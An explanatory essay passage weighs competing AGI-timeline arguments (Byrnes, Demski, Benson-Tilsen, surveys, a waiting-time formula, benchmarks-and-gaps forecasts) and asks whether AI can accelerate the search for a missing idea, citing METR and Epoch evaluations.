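Byrnes expects very little work to remain after the discovery. He thinks superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research after the new method first does anything impressive. He expects this step to last two years at most, and possibly no time at all. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, implies millions of person-years for the same step, by Byrnes's account. Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics card would have enough computing power to train a human-level AI.

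Byrnes's reason is that language models get most of their ability by imitating people, so they become useful early and then have trouble going further. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and go by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks anything that could stop such a system short of superintelligence would also have stopped it from becoming useful, so most of the work would be done by the time anyone noticed it.

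On this view, AI could be both far off and sudden. If somebody found the idea in 2040 and the method first did something impressive in 2041, superintelligence would follow by 2043. Someone who predicted 2043 today would be right about the delay, but badly wrong to infer many years of warning from it.

A critic replied under the essay that a weaker version of the method would come first, that developers would probably combine it with language models, and that it would first work on huge computers. Programs took many years to pass through the human range at chess and go. The critic estimated that AlphaZero-like systems gain 2 to 4 standard deviations, measured on the spread of human players, for each tenfold increase in computing power. In practice, the critic expected each tenfold increase to add about 1.2 standard deviations when AI matches top humans. At that rate, going from the best human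 to three standard deviations beyond would take about 300 times as much computing power, compared with 6 to 32 times at the rates for go.

Byrnes answers that a slow transition needs a specific bottleneck, and he cannot think of one. The critic suggests efficiency, since an early version might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain and take years to improve. The history of other technologies supports the critic. Byrnes mentions nuclear chain reactions as arguably a sudden breakthrough, but the first bomb came six and a half years after the discovery of fission, despite an enormous effort. The same step could be much shorter for AI because an algorithm doesn't need an isotope separation plant, but two years is an optimistic upper limit.

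### The case that ordinary research is enough

Demski expected progress to continue because developers had already changed their methods when the old ones reached their limits. They first trained language models to predict human text, which limited the models to roughly what people can write. In 2022 they added training on human ratings, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. In 2024 they added training on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the models no longer depended on human judgement for those problems. According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), this became a standard stage of training in 2025, and models developed strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps.

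An observer of the debate objected that Demski could suggest a fix for each shortcoming Benson-Tilsen named, but there would always be another that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that researchers who fail to improve an AI can try again, so they do not need a complete theory of intelligence before they start. He added that if AI becomes good enough at AI research, it can help fix the remaining shortcomings.

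Benson-Tilsen understood Demski to give AGI about a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. Demski said his forecast depended heavily on whom he had talked to last. His median was decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after talking with Kokotajlo. If an informed person's forecast can move that far without any new experiment, the arguments on both sides are probably weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

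In the discussion under *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes (2026) gave an example that helps explain how ordinary training can produce such large jumps. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and a model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 10²⁰ attempts, or effectively never. If training raises the rate to 95 per cent per step, the model will solve it 36 per cent of the time. Byrnes's point was that the model has learned no fundamentally new method. But the example also supports his opponents, because the model became useful without one.

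Some people take a middle position, naming a missing ability that they think researchers can supply. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that large companies get so little humanlike labour out of language models because the models lack *continual learning*, the ability to keep improving on the job. He saw an even chance that by 2032 AI could learn any office job as easily as a person. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes doubts that imitation can ever teach this ability. A reader replied that he had defined it too narrowly and pointed to a February 2026 method from the company Sakana that turns a document directly into a small change to a model's parameters. The method adds knowledge quickly, but learning a profession is harder than storing a document.

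Others think the missing ingredient is reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. For a 90 per cent success rate, the tasks would have to be closer to hours or days long.

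This gap is too large to come from random slips. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, the tasks it completed 90 per cent of the time would be about one-seventh as long as those it completed half the time. A fall from years to days is at least ten times larger. The failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks, some of them short, that the model can hardly do at all. Making the model slightly more careful would not fix them. The two sides disagree about whether these failures come from one missing ingredient or from many separate causes.

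### What surveys of researchers asked

The largest survey, from late 2023, covered 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those contacted. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. The milestones are almost the same, so much of the 69-year difference must come from the wording of the questions.

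Neither question was about whether an idea was missing. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence came closer in a survey published in 2025, which had 475 respondents, mostly academics. Asked how likely it was that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, 76 per cent said "unlikely" or "very unlikely". But people could give that answer whether they expected ordinary research to fill the gap within five years or expected to wait fifty.

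Both surveys are now out of date. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that many experts were sceptical of early dates in 2025, then suddenly began to predict in early 2026 that AI would soon improve itself explosively. It also argues that AI improved gradually throughout this period.

### Putting a time on an unknown discovery

A forecaster who cannot describe the missing idea can still use the length of the search so far. Suppose each unit of effort has the same chance of finding the idea, but nobody knows that chance. Call the rate of discovery r. If r were known, the chance of finding nothing after effort E would be e^(−rE). Since r is unknown, the forecaster spreads belief over all possible rates in proportion to e^(−cr), which makes low rates more likely than high ones. Averaging over them gives:

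*chance of finding nothing after effort E = c ÷ (E + c)*

The constant c is the effort after which the forecaster would originally have expected even odds of success. Dividing the chance of finding nothing after effort E + F by the chance of finding nothing after effort E gives the forecast:

*chance of still lacking the idea after further effort F = (E + c) ÷ (E + c + F)*

AI has been a field of research for 70 years. With c = 1, the chance of still lacking the idea after ten more years is 71 ÷ 81, which leaves a 12 per cent chance of finding it. But far more people work on AI now than in 1956. If effort doubles every ten years, researchers will put in as much effort over the next decade as in all the years before it. Counting past effort as 10 units and the next decade's effort as another 10 raises the chance to 48 per cent.

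| What the forecaster counts | Past effort (E) | Next decade (F) | c | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 70 | 10 | 1 | 12% |
| Years | 70 | 10 | 70 | 7% |
| Research effort | 10 | 10 | 1 | 48% |
| Research effort | 10 | 10 | 10 | 33% |
| Research effort, with little of it relevant in the next decade | 10 | 2 | 1 | 15% |

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, uses a closely related model for the arrival of AGI as a whole. Davidson set the prior by comparing AGI with other ambitious research goals, and counted attempts in years, in researchers' work and in computing power. His central case for years corresponds to a c of about 300, which gives a 4 per cent chance that AGI arrives in the 16 years to 2036. The other counts gave higher chances, and his overall central estimate was about 8 per cent.

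The choice of what to count matters more than the algebra. Benson-Tilsen would object to counting all AI research, because he thinks most of it applies and scales up existing ideas. The last row of the table represents his view and gives an answer close to that from counting years.

The model also assumes that one discovery is enough. If n discoveries are needed one after another, each with the same unknown rate, the chance of making them all in the next decade is the chance of making one, raised to the nth power. A 48 per cent chance for one discovery becomes 23 per cent for two and 11 per cent for three.

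An optimist would object to treating the past 70 years as a failure. Researchers invented neural networks, the transformer design behind language models, and training by reward, and these may be three of the ideas general AI needs. Counting them as three successes in 70 years raises the chance of another in the next ten years from 12 to 41 per cent. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because each discovery can make the next one easier.

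The formula also assumes that the idea is necessary. If the chance of that is only 60 per cent, the 52 per cent chance of a search longer than ten years becomes a 31 per cent chance that the search delays general AI that long. To argue that a long delay is likely, a sceptic would have to show more than that something may be missing.

### Forecasts that list the gaps

Another method starts from what AI can already do and estimates how long each remaining gap will take to close. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic developed this *benchmarks-and-gaps* method for *AI 2027* to forecast when an AI could do the coding work of a leading company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. They estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. They then added time for the ways real work differs from those tasks, such as longer projects, larger codebases and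 slower feedback, and adjusted for AI speeding up its own development. The median dates ranged from 2027 to 2032, depending on the forecaster.

Unlike the waiting-time formula, this approach lets people check whether each gap closes on schedule. But the list ended with an allowance for gaps that nobody had thought of, which would include a missing idea. The forecasters had to guess the size of that allowance, so their method cannot settle the dispute with Benson-Tilsen.

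A critic who writes as titotal attacked the mathematics in 2025. One version assumed that the length of task AI could manage would keep doubling, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the last. All the doublings together then take only ten times as long as the first, so a curve like this produces an early date almost regardless of the data. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, AI can manage tasks of infinite length after 45 months, however short the tasks it started with.

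In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, mainly because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. A few months later, the group moved its dates about a year and a half earlier. Frequent revision is reasonable when evidence arrives quickly, but changes this large show that the published medians are a weak guide to the actual date.

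### Whether AI can find the missing idea

If AI can do the research, the slow pace of past discoveries may be a poor guide to the pace of future ones. Byrnes predicted in 2025 that language models would help find the new method only as other software tools do. He cited the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved in more than 160 years, as an example of how a simple idea can stay hidden despite a large reward. In September 2026, Axios' *AI is changing math* reported that an unreleased version of Claude had greatly improved on decades-old work related to the hypothesis, and that GPT-6 Astra had produced new results in six areas of mathematics and computer science. A proof of the hypothesis followed in November, so Byrnes's example is now evidence that AI can find things that people could not.

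Byrnes had already explained in the same 2026 discussion why such results did not change his mind. A reader wrote that mathematical discoveries very often consist of a small new idea that rearranges familiar ones. Byrnes replied that this is true only of sufficiently small steps. He contrasted them with the two centuries in which mathematicians built modern number theory, and with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and go in 72-hour runs. He added that a mathematician can usually understand an AI's result with existing concepts. He still says that language models lack a kind of "figuring things out" and always will. But if the missing idea about intelligence is a small rearrangement of familiar ones, current AI might be able to find it.

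The Riemann hypothesis, however, has a precise statement, and anyone with the training can check a proof. An AI looking for the missing idea about intelligence has no equivalent test, because nobody can state what that idea is.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI can speed up the search, but thinks it is unlikely to more than double its pace. He says that most people never have an idea of the kind required, and that working three times faster on the wrong thing does not help. Part of this argument is arithmetic. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone:

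*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)*

If coding and running experiments make up half the work, and AI makes that half instantaneous, the search goes only twice as fast. If they make up nine-tenths of the work, it goes ten times as fast. The two sides disagree mainly about this fraction, which nobody can measure for a discovery that has not happened.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

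This counts strongly against the view that AI is no more useful to researchers than earlier software. It is weaker evidence about a missing idea, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and Benson-Tilsen's doubts concern a different kind of work. In the waiting-time formula, with E = 10 and c = 1, doubling the next decade's relevant effort from 10 to 20 would raise the chance of discovery from 48 to 65 per cent. If AI doubled the pace of only half the work, the chance would be 55 per cent.

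The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

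One would expect these weaknesses if models lacked an idea about how to generate and judge new thoughts, but also if developers had mostly trained them on tasks that are scored automatically. The test comes from one organisation, and a model that reaches 82 per cent of a professional standard may be close to passing or may be stuck. Testing later models on the same tasks would help to show which.

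Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, calls the nature of a similar gap, between clean and messy work, one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. He describes attempts to measure this gap by having AI managers run a real café and a real shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The gap could widen even while AI improves at both kinds of work, if it improves faster at clean work.

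Byrnes expects the new method to come from researchers experimenting with small models, which need little computing power. If he is right, AI agents could run thousands of such experiments, and an automated search looks more practical than he allows. But he also expects early versions of the method to look unimpressive and do less than existing language models. An agent that keeps whatever scores best would discard these versions. To recognise their promise, it would need the open-ended judgement that Epoch found lacking.
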